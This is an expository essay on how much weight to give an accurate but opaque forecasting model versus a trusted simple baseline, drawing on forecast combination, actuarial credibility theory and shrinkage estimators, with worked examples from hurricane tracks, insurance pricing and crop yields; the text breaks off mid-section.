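# How much to rely on a capable opaque model when a trusted simple one is available

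## The problem and the arithmetic of combining two predictions

Forecast combination merges two or more predictions of the same quantity into one. Weather services, insurers and economic forecasters do it routinely. Combining predictions is difficult when one comes from a model whose workings and limits people understand, and the other from a model that scores better but whose reasoning nobody can follow. Someone then has to decide how much to rely on each without knowing whether the better score will last.

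Early on 8 October 2026, forecasters in Miami had to decide how much to rely on models that disagreed about the path of Hurricane Isaias. The storm was strengthening in the Gulf, and they expected it to approach the northern coast the next day. Models that solve the equations of atmospheric physics predicted a track further west than models that learn patterns from past weather. In the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), the forecaster on duty kept the official track close to the previous one. The forecaster relied on the average of many runs of Google DeepMind's machine-learning model and on a consensus product that weights several models by past performance and tries to correct their biases, because these had been "our best performing track guidance this year".

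Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Florida panhandle, as a Category 2 hurricane. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, relays preliminary figures from the weather company HurriLab showing that the main physics-based systems put landfall too far west and at least a day too late, while DeepMind's model had the timing right to within a few hours three days ahead. Leaning toward DeepMind's model was therefore the right choice, but one storm is very little evidence of how far to lean. The outcome would have seemed to vindicate a forecaster who gave the model 60% of the weight as well as one who gave it all the weight.

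### Simple, interpretable, trusted, accurate

Simplicity, interpretability, accuracy and trust are different properties, and a model can have some without the others. Describing the Isaias decision as a choice between a simple, familiar model and an accurate, mysterious one blurs them. A model is simple if it has few parts. It is interpretable if a person can follow how it got from its inputs to a particular output. It is accurate if its predictions are close to what happens. The evidence for accuracy is the model's record, meaning its past predictions on cases it had not seen, scored against the outcomes. A model is trusted, in the sense that matters for this problem, if people understand its mechanism and limits well enough to say roughly when it will fail. In ordinary speech, people also say they trust a model because it has done well, but that describes only its record.

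A trusted baseline is usually simple, but it doesn't have to be. Nobody could check a global physics model's calculations by hand, but meteorologists know which equations it solves and which processes it represents only coarsely. A model is opaque if we can measure its accuracy but can't follow its reasons for a given output. Lowry, a Miami meteorologist who admires the DeepMind model, says of such models in an interview with Meszaros (2026), *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, "We also don't know why they might get a forecast wrong."

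The 2025 Atlantic hurricane season shows how little the four properties go together. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares track forecasts for the same set of storms. Three days ahead, a model called CLIPER5 missed by 293.5 nautical miles on average. It uses only the typical behaviour of past storms and the current storm's own motion, with no information about the state of the atmosphere. It is about as simple and interpretable as a hurricane model can be, and the National Hurricane Center uses it as the baseline for no skill. The GFS, the American physics-based global model, missed by 128.6 nautical miles, and the average of many runs of DeepMind's model missed by 66.5. Averaging removes some scatter by itself, so part of the gap between these two may not be due to machine learning. The figures come from 103 forecasts, but these provide less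 evidence than 103 independent forecasts would, because the center issues one every six hours and many concern the same storm on the same day.

A model's accuracy also depends on the task. Five days ahead, the DeepMind average missed by 173.1 miles and the European centre's physics-based model by 174.5, a negligible difference. Although the DeepMind model had the best track forecast for Isaias, the center's director told Meszaros that the official blend did better on the storm's strength.

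### Squared error, bias and correlation

Deciding how much to rely on each of two models requires a measure of error. The usual choice is mean squared error, the average over many cases of the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Squaring makes one miss of 10 count as much as a hundred misses of 1, which suits problems where large misses do disproportionate damage.

Mean squared error splits exactly into two parts:

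mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is a model's average error. Variance is the average squared distance of the errors from that average, and its square root is the standard deviation. A model that runs 1 unit low on average, with a standard deviation of 2, has a mean squared error of 1² + 2² = 5. Adding 1 to every forecast would correct a steady bias like this one, but there is no similarly easy way to remove the variance.

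A bias measured in one season may not persist. In 2025 the National Hurricane Center's official five-day Atlantic forecasts missed by 162 nautical miles on average, and Cangialosi and colleagues calculate that the forecast position lay, on average, 120 miles to the east-northeast of the storm. Over the previous five seasons, the corresponding bias was only 11 miles. Anyone who shifts the 2026 forecasts by 120 miles to correct the bias is assuming that 64 forecasts from one unusual season reveal a lasting fault.

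Combining two models also involves their error correlation, ρ, which measures how far they tend to err in the same direction on the same cases. It runs from −1 (always opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). The economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger showed why it matters in the 1969 paper that began the modern study of combining forecasts. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, reproduce their example, in which two statistical methods predict the passenger miles flown in each month of 1953. The methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, while the plain average of their forecasts had a mean squared error of 150.

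Averaging helped most in months when the two methods missed in opposite directions. In July one missed by −24 and the other by +10, so the average missed by only −7. In March they missed by 18 and 24, and averaging barely helped, with a miss of 21. Over the twelve months, the correlation between the two sets of errors was roughly 0.55. If it had been zero, the average would have scored about 96.

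*Combining Forecasts* (2020) describes negatively related errors as ideal but rare in practice, with forecasts almost always positively correlated and often highly so. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues explain in *Forecast combinations* (2022) that forecasters tend to use overlapping information and similar methods. This correlation can greatly reduce the gain from combining forecasts. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines 28 models that contributed to a shared set of COVID-19 forecasts in the United States. Combining them should have improved accuracy by 97% if their errors were independent, but the observed improvement was 34%. Bias in individual models probably explains some of the shortfall, but the correlations were also severe, often above 0.95 within a family of models, so the 28 models provided only a handful of distinct forecasts.

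### The weight on the opaque model

Let w be the weight on the opaque model's prediction, so that the trusted baseline gets 1 − w. Write σs for the standard deviation of the baseline's errors and σo for that of the opaque model's errors. If neither model is biased, the mean squared error of the combination is

w²σo² + (1 − w)²σs² + 2w(1 − w)ρσsσo

Plotted against w this is a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point is where the slope is zero, and solving for that point gives the weight that Bates and Granger proposed:

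w* = (σs² − ρσsσo) / (σs² + σo² − 2ρσsσo)

The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* confirm that this is a minimum, and add that the formula does not require the two models to err in opposite directions. Negatively correlated errors are better, but combining can reduce error without them.

Suppose the baseline's typical error is 2 and the opaque model's is 1. Their squared errors are then 4 and 1. If the errors are unrelated, w* = 4/5 = 0.8, and the combination has a squared error of 0.8. That is lower than the opaque model's 1, even though the model mixed in is four times worse by the same measure. Everything now depends on ρ:

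| Error correlation ρ | Weight on opaque model, w* | Weight on baseline | Combined squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.80 |

The last two rows look odd, but they follow from how the two models' errors are related. Suppose the opaque model predicts 50 and the baseline predicts 60. With ρ = 0, on average a fifth of that gap is the opaque model's error, so the best forecast is 52. With ρ = 0.5, the baseline's error is the opaque model's error plus unrelated noise, so the baseline adds no information and the best forecast stays at 50. With ρ = 0.8, the baseline shares the opaque model's errors and exaggerates them by a factor of 1.6 on average. Since the baseline's prediction is the higher one, both are probably too high. The baseline is therefore still informative,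 but the best forecast moves away from it, to about 46.7.

The general rule follows from the formula. The baseline earns a positive weight only if

ρ < σo/σs

In the running example the threshold is 1/2. If the opaque model improved until its typical error was 0.5, the threshold would fall to 1/4. So as the opaque model improves, the baseline has to be more independent of it to be worth including.

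The hurricane figures allow only a rough comparison, because they are average distances rather than standard deviations and they include bias. In 2025, the ratio of the DeepMind average's error to the GFS's was about 0.52 at three days, close to the running example. Against the European physics model, the ratio was 0.65 at three days and 0.99 at five. At 0.99, a physics forecast would deserve some weight unless its errors were almost perfectly correlated with the DeepMind average's. Average errors alone cannot determine whether a forecast deserves weight, because they leave out ρ.

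Negative weights can be useful in practice. In *TaiJi*, Wang, Li and Wang (2026) trained a small neural network to combine three machine-learning weather models with two physics-based forecasts, using weights that must sum to one but can be negative. On weather from 2020, the combination beat the best single forecast for nearly every variable and range up to ten days. The network also adds a learned correction to the weighted sum, so this result does not isolate the effect of negative weights. Negative weights are risky when the correlation is estimated badly. If the true correlation in the running example is 0, a forecaster who believes it is 0.8 and sets w at 1.33 gets a squared error of 2.2, more than twice that of the opaque model alone.

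The weight on the opaque model, w, need not be exact. If the two models' errors are unrelated, any w between 0.6 and 1 beats the opaque model alone. A plain average (w = 0.5) does worse, with a squared error of 1.25 compared with 1 for the opaque model.

A recent British test comes close to this arithmetic, except that the trusted model was the more accurate one for most of the forecast range. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, combined temperature forecasts for sites across the United Kingdom in the winter of 2024–25. The Met Office's physics-based system, the trusted baseline, beat the European centre's machine-learning system out to day four and lost to it on day five. The researchers gave 80% of the weight to whichever model was better at each range and 20% to the other, and the blend beat the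 better model at every range. They identified the better model from the same months on which they scored the blend, which a working forecaster could not do, but a check on July 2025 also favoured the blend.

The same researchers then paired the machine-learning system with the European centre's physics model, and this blend did worse than the ones containing the Met Office model across almost all ranges. This is partly because the machine-learning system had learned from a reconstruction of past weather made with the European physics model, so the two share some behaviour despite working in entirely different ways. An opaque model trained on a baseline's output can inherit the baseline's mistakes, in which case the baseline is a poor check on it.

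How much did this cost? Sop Nkuiate and colleagues split the blend's score into the weighted average of its members' scores minus a term for their disagreement. For squared error the same accounting reads

combined error = w × (opaque error) + (1 − w) × (baseline error) − w(1 − w) × (mean squared disagreement)

which in the running example, with unrelated errors and w = 0.8, gives 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.8. In the British data, two days ahead, disagreement cut the score by about 12% when the machine-learning system was paired with the Met Office model and by about 9% when it was paired with its European relative. That is a modest difference. The researchers put most of the advantage of the Met Office blends down to the Met Office model simply being better. Diversity helps, but it does not rescue a weak partner.

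### What the formula takes for granted

Bates and Granger's weight is the best available if the forecaster knows σs, σo and ρ, neither model is biased, and the errors keep behaving as they have in the past. In practice, forecasters must estimate the variances and correlations from past errors, which adds error to the weight (Wang et al., 2022). Getting ρ wrong can be enough to undo the benefit of combining. If the true correlation is 0.5 but the forecaster assumes the errors are unrelated and sets w at 0.8, the squared error is 1.12, and ignoring the baseline would have been better.

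If the opaque model in the running example develops an unnoticed bias of 1, the combination at w = 0.8 takes on a bias of 0.8, and its squared error rises from 0.8 to 1.44. Squared error also treats a miss to the east and a miss to the west alike, but one may do more harm than the other to a coastal town, and that would change the best weights.

The assumption that the world doesn't change is the hardest to defend, and it was already doubtful in the airline data. The combined forecast erred in the same direction every month from May to December of 1953, which is drift within a single year. Liu and Vasnev show that adding half of the previous month's error to each new forecast cuts the squared error from 150 to 103, a larger gain than combining had produced. A regime shift, a change in the process that generates the data, can make the whole record unrepresentative, so a weight of 0.8 fitted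 before the shift may be badly wrong.

The formula's weights depend only on the variances and correlation of the two models' errors, not on whether anyone can explain the models. Opacity matters because it makes those numbers harder to estimate for conditions the record does not cover. People who understand how a trusted baseline works have some idea of how σs will change in such conditions, but for an opaque model they have little beyond the record to go on.

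People who work on the problem have responded to these gaps in five ways. Some estimate the weight from the record, using methods such as credibility theory, shrinkage and stacking, which differ in how much they let limited data change it. Others fix the weight in advance because they expect a rough weight to do less harm than a badly estimated one. A more cautious group bases decisions on the simple model and uses the opaque one only as advice, because they would give up some accuracy for a model whose limits they know. Their opponents follow the more accurate model whether or not they understand it, because they consider a good record on unseen cases better evidence than a good explanation. Some engineers limit the harm a wrong answer from the opaque model can do instead of trying to find the right weight.

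## Letting the record set the weight: credibility theory

An insurer that has covered a delivery firm for two years has two estimates of what the firm will cost next year. The firm's own claims concern the right client, but two years of claims may reflect little more than luck. The average for all delivery firms rests on far more data, nearly all of it about other firms. Credibility theory, a branch of actuarial mathematics more than a century old, gives rules for dividing reliance between the two. The insurer expects

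cost = Z × (client's own average) + (1 − Z) × (collective average)

where Z, the credibility factor, lies between 0 and 1. Choosing Z is much like choosing the weight w on an opaque model. In both cases one estimate is stable but may not suit the case at hand, and the other may be better but has a short record.

### From full credibility to Bühlmann's formula

Under limited-fluctuation credibility, the older approach, the insurer drops the collective average once a client has enough claims. A common standard requires a 90% chance that the number of claims falls within 5% of its expected value. If claims arrive independently at a steady rate, a count with expected value n has a standard deviation of √n, and 90% of outcomes lie within about 1.645 standard deviations of the expected value. So 1.645√n must be no more than 0.05n, and n must be at least (1.645/0.05)², or about 1,082 claims. A client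 with at least 1,082 claims gets a Z of 1. A client with fewer gets a Z of √(claims/1,082), so a client with 271 claims gets a Z of about 0.5.

The 90% and the 5% are conventions, and relaxing the 5% to 10% cuts the requirement to 271 claims. A more serious fault is that the rule doesn't account for how much clients differ. If all delivery firms had the same underlying risk, the collective average would be right for each of them, and a firm's own claims should get no weight even if it had 10,000.

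In 1967 the Swiss mathematician Hans Bühlmann instead chose Z to minimise expected squared error. Suppose that clients' true averages vary around the collective average with variance a, and that one client's annual results vary around its true average with variance s². After n years, the client's observed average misses the true one by an error with variance s²/n. The collective average misses it by an error with variance a. These errors are unrelated, so the expected squared error of the blend is

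Z²s²/n + (1 − Z)²a

Its lowest point is at Z = a / (a + s²/n), which rearranges to

Z = n / (n + K), where K = s²/a

K is the variance within clients divided by the variance between them. It is also the number of years a client needs to reach a Z of 0.5. The formula is Bates and Granger's weight for two unrelated errors, except that one error shrinks as the record grows.

Suppose delivery firms average 4 claims a year, with a = 1 and s² = 4, so K = 4. A firm that has averaged 6 claims a year gets an estimate of 4.4 after one year, 5 after four years and 5.6 after sixteen. After four years the firm has 24 claims, for which the older rule gives a Z of only 0.15. Using a Z of 0.15 for all clients with four years of records gives an expected squared error of about 0.75, while Bühlmann's Z of 0.5 gives an expected squared error of 0.5.

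Clients also differ in size, and a year with 200 vans is more informative than a year with five. In 1970 Bühlmann and Erwin Straub replaced the number of years with exposure, the amount of insured activity. For a client with total exposure E, Z = E / (E + K), where K is now the within-client variance for one unit of exposure, divided by the variance between clients. If the insurer knows the variances and the model of clients is right, no formula linear in the client's results has a lower expected squared error, whatever the shape of the distributions.

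K is harder to estimate than it looks from the formula. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, calculated Bühlmann–Straub weights for Waymo's driverless cars from 648 crashes over an estimated 116 million miles in four American cities. Waymo had to report these crashes regardless of fault, so they far outnumber liability claims. Z was 0.46 for Phoenix, with 47 million miles, and 0.12 for Austin, with 7 million. Austin's low Z pulled its estimate from 10.15 crashes per million miles down to 6.12, close to the overall rate of 5.59.

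These weights imply a K of about 56 million miles. K is so large because Jang measured the variance within each city from the scatter across software versions and quarters. If crashes occurred at random around a fixed rate for each city, a rough calculation from the same totals would put K below 1 million miles and every city's Z above 0.9. Anyone estimating K has to decide which changes within a client's history count as noise, and here that decision determines whether Austin's record gets little of the weight or most of it.

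### The weight an opaque model has earned

Bühlmann built the theory for clients, but the algebra carries over to models. For each past case, subtract the baseline's prediction from the opaque model's to get the departure that the opaque model proposed. Then subtract the baseline's prediction from the outcome to get the departure that happened. If the baseline predicted 60, the opaque model predicted 50 and the outcome was 52, the proposed departure was −10 and the realised one was −8. Fitting a straight line through the origin to the realised departures against the proposed ones gives

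slope = sum of (proposed × realised) / sum of (proposed²)

This slope is the weight w that would have minimised squared error over the record. If neither model is biased, it converges to Bates and Granger's w* as the record grows. A slope of 0.8 means that, on average, four-fifths of each proposed departure came true. If the slope is zero, the departures carried no information, and the baseline alone would have done as well. If the baseline is biased, the slope can partly reflect a correction that adding a constant would also have made. Fitting the line with an intercept corrects for this.

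A short record can produce a high slope by luck. A sceptic can allow for this with a prior, a statement of belief before seeing the record, that centres the true slope on zero with a standard deviation of τ. Let σ² be the variance of the realised departures around the line, and let D be the average squared size of the proposed departures. With normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives

w = slope × n / (n + K), where K = σ² / (τ²D)

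Jang derives a weight of the same form for a city's departure from the overall crash rate, also from a prior centred on zero.

Suppose K = 9 and the observed slope is 0.8. After 9 cases the multiplier is 9/18, so w = 0.4. After 81 cases it is 81/90, so w = 0.72. The weight rises because a longer record gives the sceptic less reason to attribute the same slope to luck.

K is large when outcomes are noisy, when the two models rarely disagree by much, or when the forecaster starts out very sceptical. For example, K = 9 when σ = 3, the typical proposed departure is 2 (so D = 4) and τ = 0.5. After nine cases, the slope then has a standard error of 0.5, so a model whose departures were worthless would still show a slope of 0.8 or more about one time in eighteen. After 81 cases the standard error is 0.17, and luck is no longer a plausible explanation for a slope that large.

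A forecaster can estimate σ² and D from the record but must choose τ by judgement. In this example, doubling τ to 1 raises w after nine cases from 0.4 to 0.64, and halving it to 0.25 lowers w to 0.16. After 81 cases, the same two choices give w values of 0.78 and 0.55. The choice of τ therefore matters most when the record is short, which is also when the forecaster has the least evidence to base it on.

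Too much scepticism makes forecasts less accurate. In the earlier example, the baseline has a typical error of 2, the opaque model has a typical error of 1, and their errors are unrelated. The models disagree by much more than the noise that remains after combining them, so even a sceptic with τ = 0.5 has a K of only 0.64 and should reach a weight of about 0.75 after nine cases. A forecaster who used K = 9 would still be at 0.4, with a squared error of 1.6, which is twice the best achievable and worse than using the opaque model alone.

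The count n must also be the number of independent cases, and forecasts for the same hurricane are not independent. If 81 forecasts cover only nine storms, the weight should be closer to 0.4 than to 0.72.

Bühlmann's insurer can estimate the collective average from thousands of clients, but a forecaster with a single opaque model has no such population and must choose where to centre the prior. Centring it on zero gives the model no weight until it has a record. If records existed for many comparable models, the forecaster could estimate the centre and spread of the prior from them, much as James–Stein estimation does for groups of averages.

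### Joining a neural network to a standard tariff

Insurers face the choice between a trusted baseline and an opaque model when they set prices. Their usual tariff is a generalised linear model, a regression in which each characteristic of a policy, such as the driver's age, multiplies the expected number of claims by a factor that anyone can read from a table. The opaque alternative is a neural network, which can find patterns that the table misses.

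In 2019 Wüthrich and Schelldorfer proposed the combined actuarial neural network, which keeps the tariff and trains a network to correct it. In its simplest form,

prediction = tariff prediction × exp(network's correction)

A correction of 0 leaves the tariff as it is, and a correction of 0.2 raises the prediction by 22%. Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts (2025) also test a flexible form in which training sets the weights on the tariff and the correction, in *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data*, a benchmark first posted in 2023. They use motor insurance data from Australia, Belgium, France and Norway, with 67,856 records in the smallest dataset (Australia) and 668,897 in the largest (France). They also fit a new regression to imitate the finished network, so that an insurer can convert the patterns the network learned into a tariff table.

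Training chooses the weights in the flexible form to fit the same data that shaped the correction, so they are not credibility factors. Techniques such as early stopping discourage overfitting, but the formula has no K to pull the prediction back toward the tariff when data are thin. An insurer that wanted this safeguard could regress actual departures from the tariff on those the network proposed, using policies withheld from training, and shrink the slope.

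Suppose the tariff predicts 0.07 claims a year and the network typically changes that figure by 0.02. With τ = 0.5, K is about 700 policy-years. The slope's multiplier would be 0.98 after a test on 36,000 policy-years, but only 0.22 for a niche product with 200. Evidence on the cost of claims accumulates more slowly, because most policies have no claims. Of the 67,856 Australian records, Holvoet and colleagues could use only 4,624 to model claim size.

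Credibility models are also an alternative to machine learning. Actuaries compared the two on anonymised records from a European agricultural insurance pool, predicting one company's claims in a final year that they had withheld from training. Boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, had a typical error of 3,066 when trained on the whole market's data. The best credibility model trained on the same data had an error of 3,154, less than 3% higher. With only the company's own data, the errors rose to 4,912 for the trees and at least 4,192 for the credibility models. The choice of data therefore mattered more than the choice of method.

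Adding a company level to the best market-wide credibility model raised its error to 5,126, and the actuaries thought the model had given the company's own experience too much weight. A single test year is weak evidence in agriculture, where claims vary with outside conditions, but it shows that estimated credibility factors can be badly wrong.

### Attention weights as credibility factors

*The Credibility Transformer* (Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich, 2024) builds an idea from credibility theory into a neural network. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, combines pieces of its input using attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. Here the pieces are the characteristics of a policy, plus one extra piece that starts with no information about the policy. In 90% of training steps, the network predicts claims from the extra piece after combining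 it with the characteristics. In the other 10%, it predicts from the extra piece alone, so the best it can predict is the portfolio average.

Richman and colleagues describe the 90% as a credibility, but they chose it by trying several values and use it only during training. When they left it on for prediction, the error rose slightly. It seems to help by making training steadier. They also interpret the attention weights as credibility factors. The extra piece's attention weight on itself averages about 6.5%, which they read as the share for collective experience, with the rest going to the policy's characteristics.

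*In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (Padayachy, Richman and colleagues, 2025) extends the network so that it also uses similar policies with known claims. For each batch of 200 policies, the network retrieves 1,000 others. It scales the claims information from each retrieved policy by v/(v + κ), where v is that policy's exposure. Attention weights then determine how much each retrieved policy affects the prediction.

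Both groups tested their networks on 67,801 French motor policies withheld from training. The table gives Poisson deviance in hundredths. This measure of error suits counts of rare events, and lower is better. Each network's figure comes from averaging the predictions of several training runs.

| Model | Error on withheld policies |
|---|---|
| Same rate for every policy | 25.445 |
| Standard regression tariff | 24.102 |
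| Plain neural network | 23.783 |
| Credibility Transformer | 23.711 |
| In-context version | 23.676 |
| Larger Credibility Transformer, credibility step off | 23.607 |
| Larger Credibility Transformer, credibility step at 98% | 23.577 |

The regression tariff achieves about 70% of the best network's improvement over a single rate. The credibility step adds little, since switching it off in the larger network worsens the result by 0.030, about the same as the variation between single training runs. The 98% setting was also the best of several scored on these same policies, so its result looks slightly better than it should. The larger 2024 network outperforms the 2025 in-context version, so consulting similar policies helped less here than using a bigger network.

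Attention weights have the form of credibility factors but lack the classical guarantee. Bühlmann's Z applies to claim averages and minimizes expected error among linear weights. An attention weight applies to lists of numbers inside the network, which later layers transform, so a weight of 6.5% on the extra piece does not mean that 6.5% of the premium comes from the portfolio average. In the original network, the rest of the weight goes to the policy's characteristics, so even a new client with no claims history would get such a weight, whereas Bühlmann would give that client's own experience a Z of zero.

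The in-context version is closer to the theory, because it uses past claims and v/(v + κ) rises with exposure. But the modeller or the training process sets κ, which need not equal any ratio of variances. Padayachy and colleagues also concede that past claims affect the attention weights, so the match with linear credibility is approximate. Their version without this effect had almost the same error, 23.678. An insurer who prefers the linear structure therefore loses very little accuracy by using it, but still has no proof that the weights are the best ones.

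### When past cases do not resemble the next one

Every version of n/(n + K) assumes that cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling past and future cases would not change what to expect of them. Each past case then counts equally toward predicting the next, and the weight rises with every case, relevant or not. A forecaster whose 81 cases all came from quiet seasons would still give the opaque model a weight of 0.72 when the first major hurricane formed.

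Jang explains that driverless cars break the assumption in two ways. A mile driven in Phoenix is less informative about Miami than about Phoenix, because the junctions, weather and number of pedestrians differ. Each software release also changes how the car drives, whereas classical credibility treats a client's risk as constant. Jang adds a separate effect for each software version, but 99% of the crashes have the same version label, so the data show little about what an update does. Insurers can also give older cases less weight when risks change over time.

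Jang makes the influence of past experience in one city on the estimate for another depend on how similar the cities are. A small neural network places areas of each city on a map according to their roads, population and crash history, and training moves areas where human drivers crash at similar rates closer together. The distance between two cities on this map gives a similarity S between 0 and 1. Boston and San Francisco score 0.87, while Los Angeles and Phoenix score 0.53. Jang assumes that similar cities' crash rates differ from the overall rate in similar ways, so the estimate for a new city relies most on data from the cities it resembles.

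With only one old city, the method amounts to multiplying what the insurer learned there by S. The same reasoning applies to the sceptic's weight. If the opaque model's slope in new conditions has a correlation of S with its slope in the old ones, and the prior is the same for both, then

w = S × slope × n / (n + K)

With S = 0.5, the weight after 81 cases is 0.36 instead of 0.72. If the slope stays at 0.8, the weight cannot exceed 0.4, however long the old record becomes, because more data from the old conditions cannot remove doubt about whether the new conditions resemble them.

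The evidence that this repair works is thin. Jang left out each of the four cities in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. The model with learned similarity scored −30.2, worse than the −28.2 of a model that treated the cities as exchangeable. Both did far better than a model that assumed a single crash rate everywhere, which scored −133.2. In simulations, it took about twelve cities to distinguish the learned similarity from a cruder measure. But those simulations assumed that the learned similarity was correct, so they show how much data a test would need, not whether the method works.

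Jang's predictions for new cities also need care. The median rates are about 1.0 crash per million miles for Denver, 1.2 for Boston and 0.7 for Miami, all far below the lowest rate in the four existing cities, 2.9 in Phoenix. This is probably because the formula for new cities leaves out the software-version effect, which multiplies the rate by about six for the version behind nearly all the crashes. An insurer who used the Denver median to price that version would probably charge far too little.

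Padayachy and colleagues tested borrowing from similar cases on a larger scale. They withheld the eleven French regions with the least exposure, about 76,000 policies, from training and had the network predict claims there without the region as an input. Using a single rate for every policy gave an error of 21.091. The network reduced this to 20.282 without using similar policies and to 20.259 with them, so borrowing increased the improvement by about 3%. These regions share a country and an insurance market with the training data, so the test is much milder than moving a driverless car to a new city.

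Discounting by similarity also requires someone to judge which conditions are alike. Jang's measure treats conditions as similar when human drivers crash at similar rates in them, so it may miss hazards peculiar to automated driving, such as unusual construction zones or emergency vehicles. Any opaque model may react to differences that nobody thought to measure, and S would then be too high.

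## Letting the record set the weight: shrinkage estimators

An agricultural agency wants to know this year's wheat yield in each of twelve districts. Crews have harvested and weighed a few plots in each district, which gives twelve measurements that are right on average but noisy. The agency also has an opaque model that predicts yields from satellite images. Its predictions have little random scatter but may be biased. The insurer started from a baseline model and departed from it only when the opaque model's performance justified doing so. The agency starts instead from its measurements, and has to decide how far to pull them toward predictions that nobody can explain. Shrinkage estimators use the gaps between the measurements and the predictions to calculate how far.

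### Twelve measurements and twelve predictions

Let m be the number of districts and σ² the variance of each measurement. Let S be the total squared gap, which is the sum over districts of (measurement − prediction)². The positive-part James–Stein estimator is

estimate = (1 − w) × measurement + w × prediction, where w = min(1, (m − 2)σ²/S)

W. James and Charles Stein published the original version in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961). The estimates can shrink toward any point the forecaster fixes beforehand, as *Reversing the Stein Effect* (2012) explains, so they can shrink toward a model's predictions.

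With m = 12 and σ² = 4, the numerator is 40, so the model gets a weight of 2/3 if the total squared gap is 60 and 1/6 if it is 240. Measurement noise alone would produce a gap of about 12 × 4 = 48. A gap of 60 therefore leaves only about 12 to attribute to the model's errors, while a gap of 240 leaves about 192, or 16 per district, which is four times the variance of a measurement.

If the agency knew the model's mean squared error, b², the best weight on the model would be σ²/(σ² + b²), and the measurement's share would have the same form as Bühlmann's Z. The agency doesn't know b², but the average squared gap, S/m, estimates σ² + b². The estimated weight uses m − 2 instead of m because the average of 1/S is larger than 1 divided by the average of S.

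The cap at 1 is the "positive part". Without it, a gap of 20 would give w = 2, and a district with a measurement of 50 and a prediction of 52 would get an estimate of 54, beyond the prediction. *Some notes on improving upon the James-Stein estimator* describes this fault and notes that the capped version dominates the uncapped one, meaning that its total expected squared error is never higher, whatever the true values, and is lower for some of them.

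The method needs at least three parallel problems. Replace m − 2 in the uncapped formula with any number a. If the measurement errors are normal, the total expected squared error is

mσ² − [2a(m − 2) − a²] × σ⁴ × (average of 1/S)

The first term is the error of the measurements alone, so shrinking helps only if the bracket is positive. This happens when a is between 0 and 2(m − 2), and the best choice is the midpoint, m − 2. With one or two districts, no positive a works, and no other rule dominates the raw measurements either. Roughly speaking, a single gap could come from a bad measurement or a bad prediction, and the agency needs several gaps to tell which kind of error is typical.

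Two mistakes would give the model too much weight. If the model was trained on these same twelve measurements, it would fit their noise, and S would be too small. And since w is proportional to σ², an agency that believed the variance was 4 when it was 2 would give the model a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/3.

### What "never worse on average" promises

James and Stein shrink toward fixed points, but a model's output may be noisy as well as biased. In 1991 Edwin Green and William Strawderman extended the method to this case. Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (2020) restate their result in *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*. One source is unbiased with variance σ², and the other may have a bias of any size. The formula above still applies, and it doesn't need the biased source's variance, which is already part of the gap between the two estimates. The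 combination dominates the unbiased source used alone. The proof treats the biased source as fixed, applies the James–Stein argument, and then averages over the values it might have taken, so the two sources must have independent errors.

The obvious alternative is to ignore bias and weight each source by its precision. With variances of 4 for the measurements and 1 for the model, this gives Bates and Granger's w = 0.8. The table compares the expected squared error per district under the two approaches, calculated from the formulas for twelve districts with a bias of the same size in each.

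| Model's bias | Measurements alone | Fixed weight of 0.8 | Green–Strawderman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 4 | 64.8 | 3.9 |

If the model is unbiased, Green and Strawderman's rule is slightly less accurate than the fixed weight, but its error stays below 4 however biased the model is. That is a strong guarantee for an opaque model, since it holds even if no one understands where the bias comes from.

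But the guarantee covers only the total expected squared error across districts. Suppose the model is exactly right in eleven districts and wrong by 6 in the twelfth. The eleven good predictions keep S low, so w is typically about a half. The total falls from 48 to about 26, but the twelfth district's expected squared error roughly triples, from 4 to between 12 and 13. This trade makes sense for an agency that cares about national output, but not for a farmer in the twelfth district whose insurance payout depends on the estimate. The agency can't tell in advance which district's estimate will get worse.

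The guarantee also weakens when some measurements are much noisier than others. Rosenman and colleagues combined a randomised trial, which gives unbiased but noisy estimates of a treatment's effect in each group of patients, with a larger observational dataset that may be biased. They set w to the total measurement variance divided by the total squared gap, weighting each group by its importance. They prove that this beats using the trial alone if no group accounts for more than a quarter of the total weighted variance. With equal variances, this requires at least four groups.

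*Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) points out that Green and Strawderman's formula also follows from a hierarchical model in which the biases are random draws. This explains why a gap in one district can help set the weight in another. If the model's biases in wheat and rice are unrelated, a good record on wheat is a poor reason to shrink the rice measurements, even though the guarantee on the total still holds.

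### Using a few labels to correct the model

The estimators so far use one number per district and ignore the individual plots. Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses the plots to measure the model's bias directly. It needs a small set of cases with known outcomes, called labels, and a large set with predictions only.

Suppose crews in one district have weighed the wheat from ten plots, and the satellite has imaged those ten and a thousand others. The weighed yields average 50. The model's predictions average 55 for the ten harvested plots and 58 for the thousand others. The model was 5 too high on average for the harvested plots, so the corrected estimate for the others is 58 − 5 = 53. Starting from the measurements gives the same result, because the model predicts an average yield 3 higher for the other plots than for the harvested ones, and 50 + 3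 = 53.

This estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, provided that the harvested plots are a random sample and the model did not train on them. Write Y for a plot's outcome, f for its prediction, n for the number of labelled plots and N for the number of unlabelled ones. The variance of the estimate is

Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N

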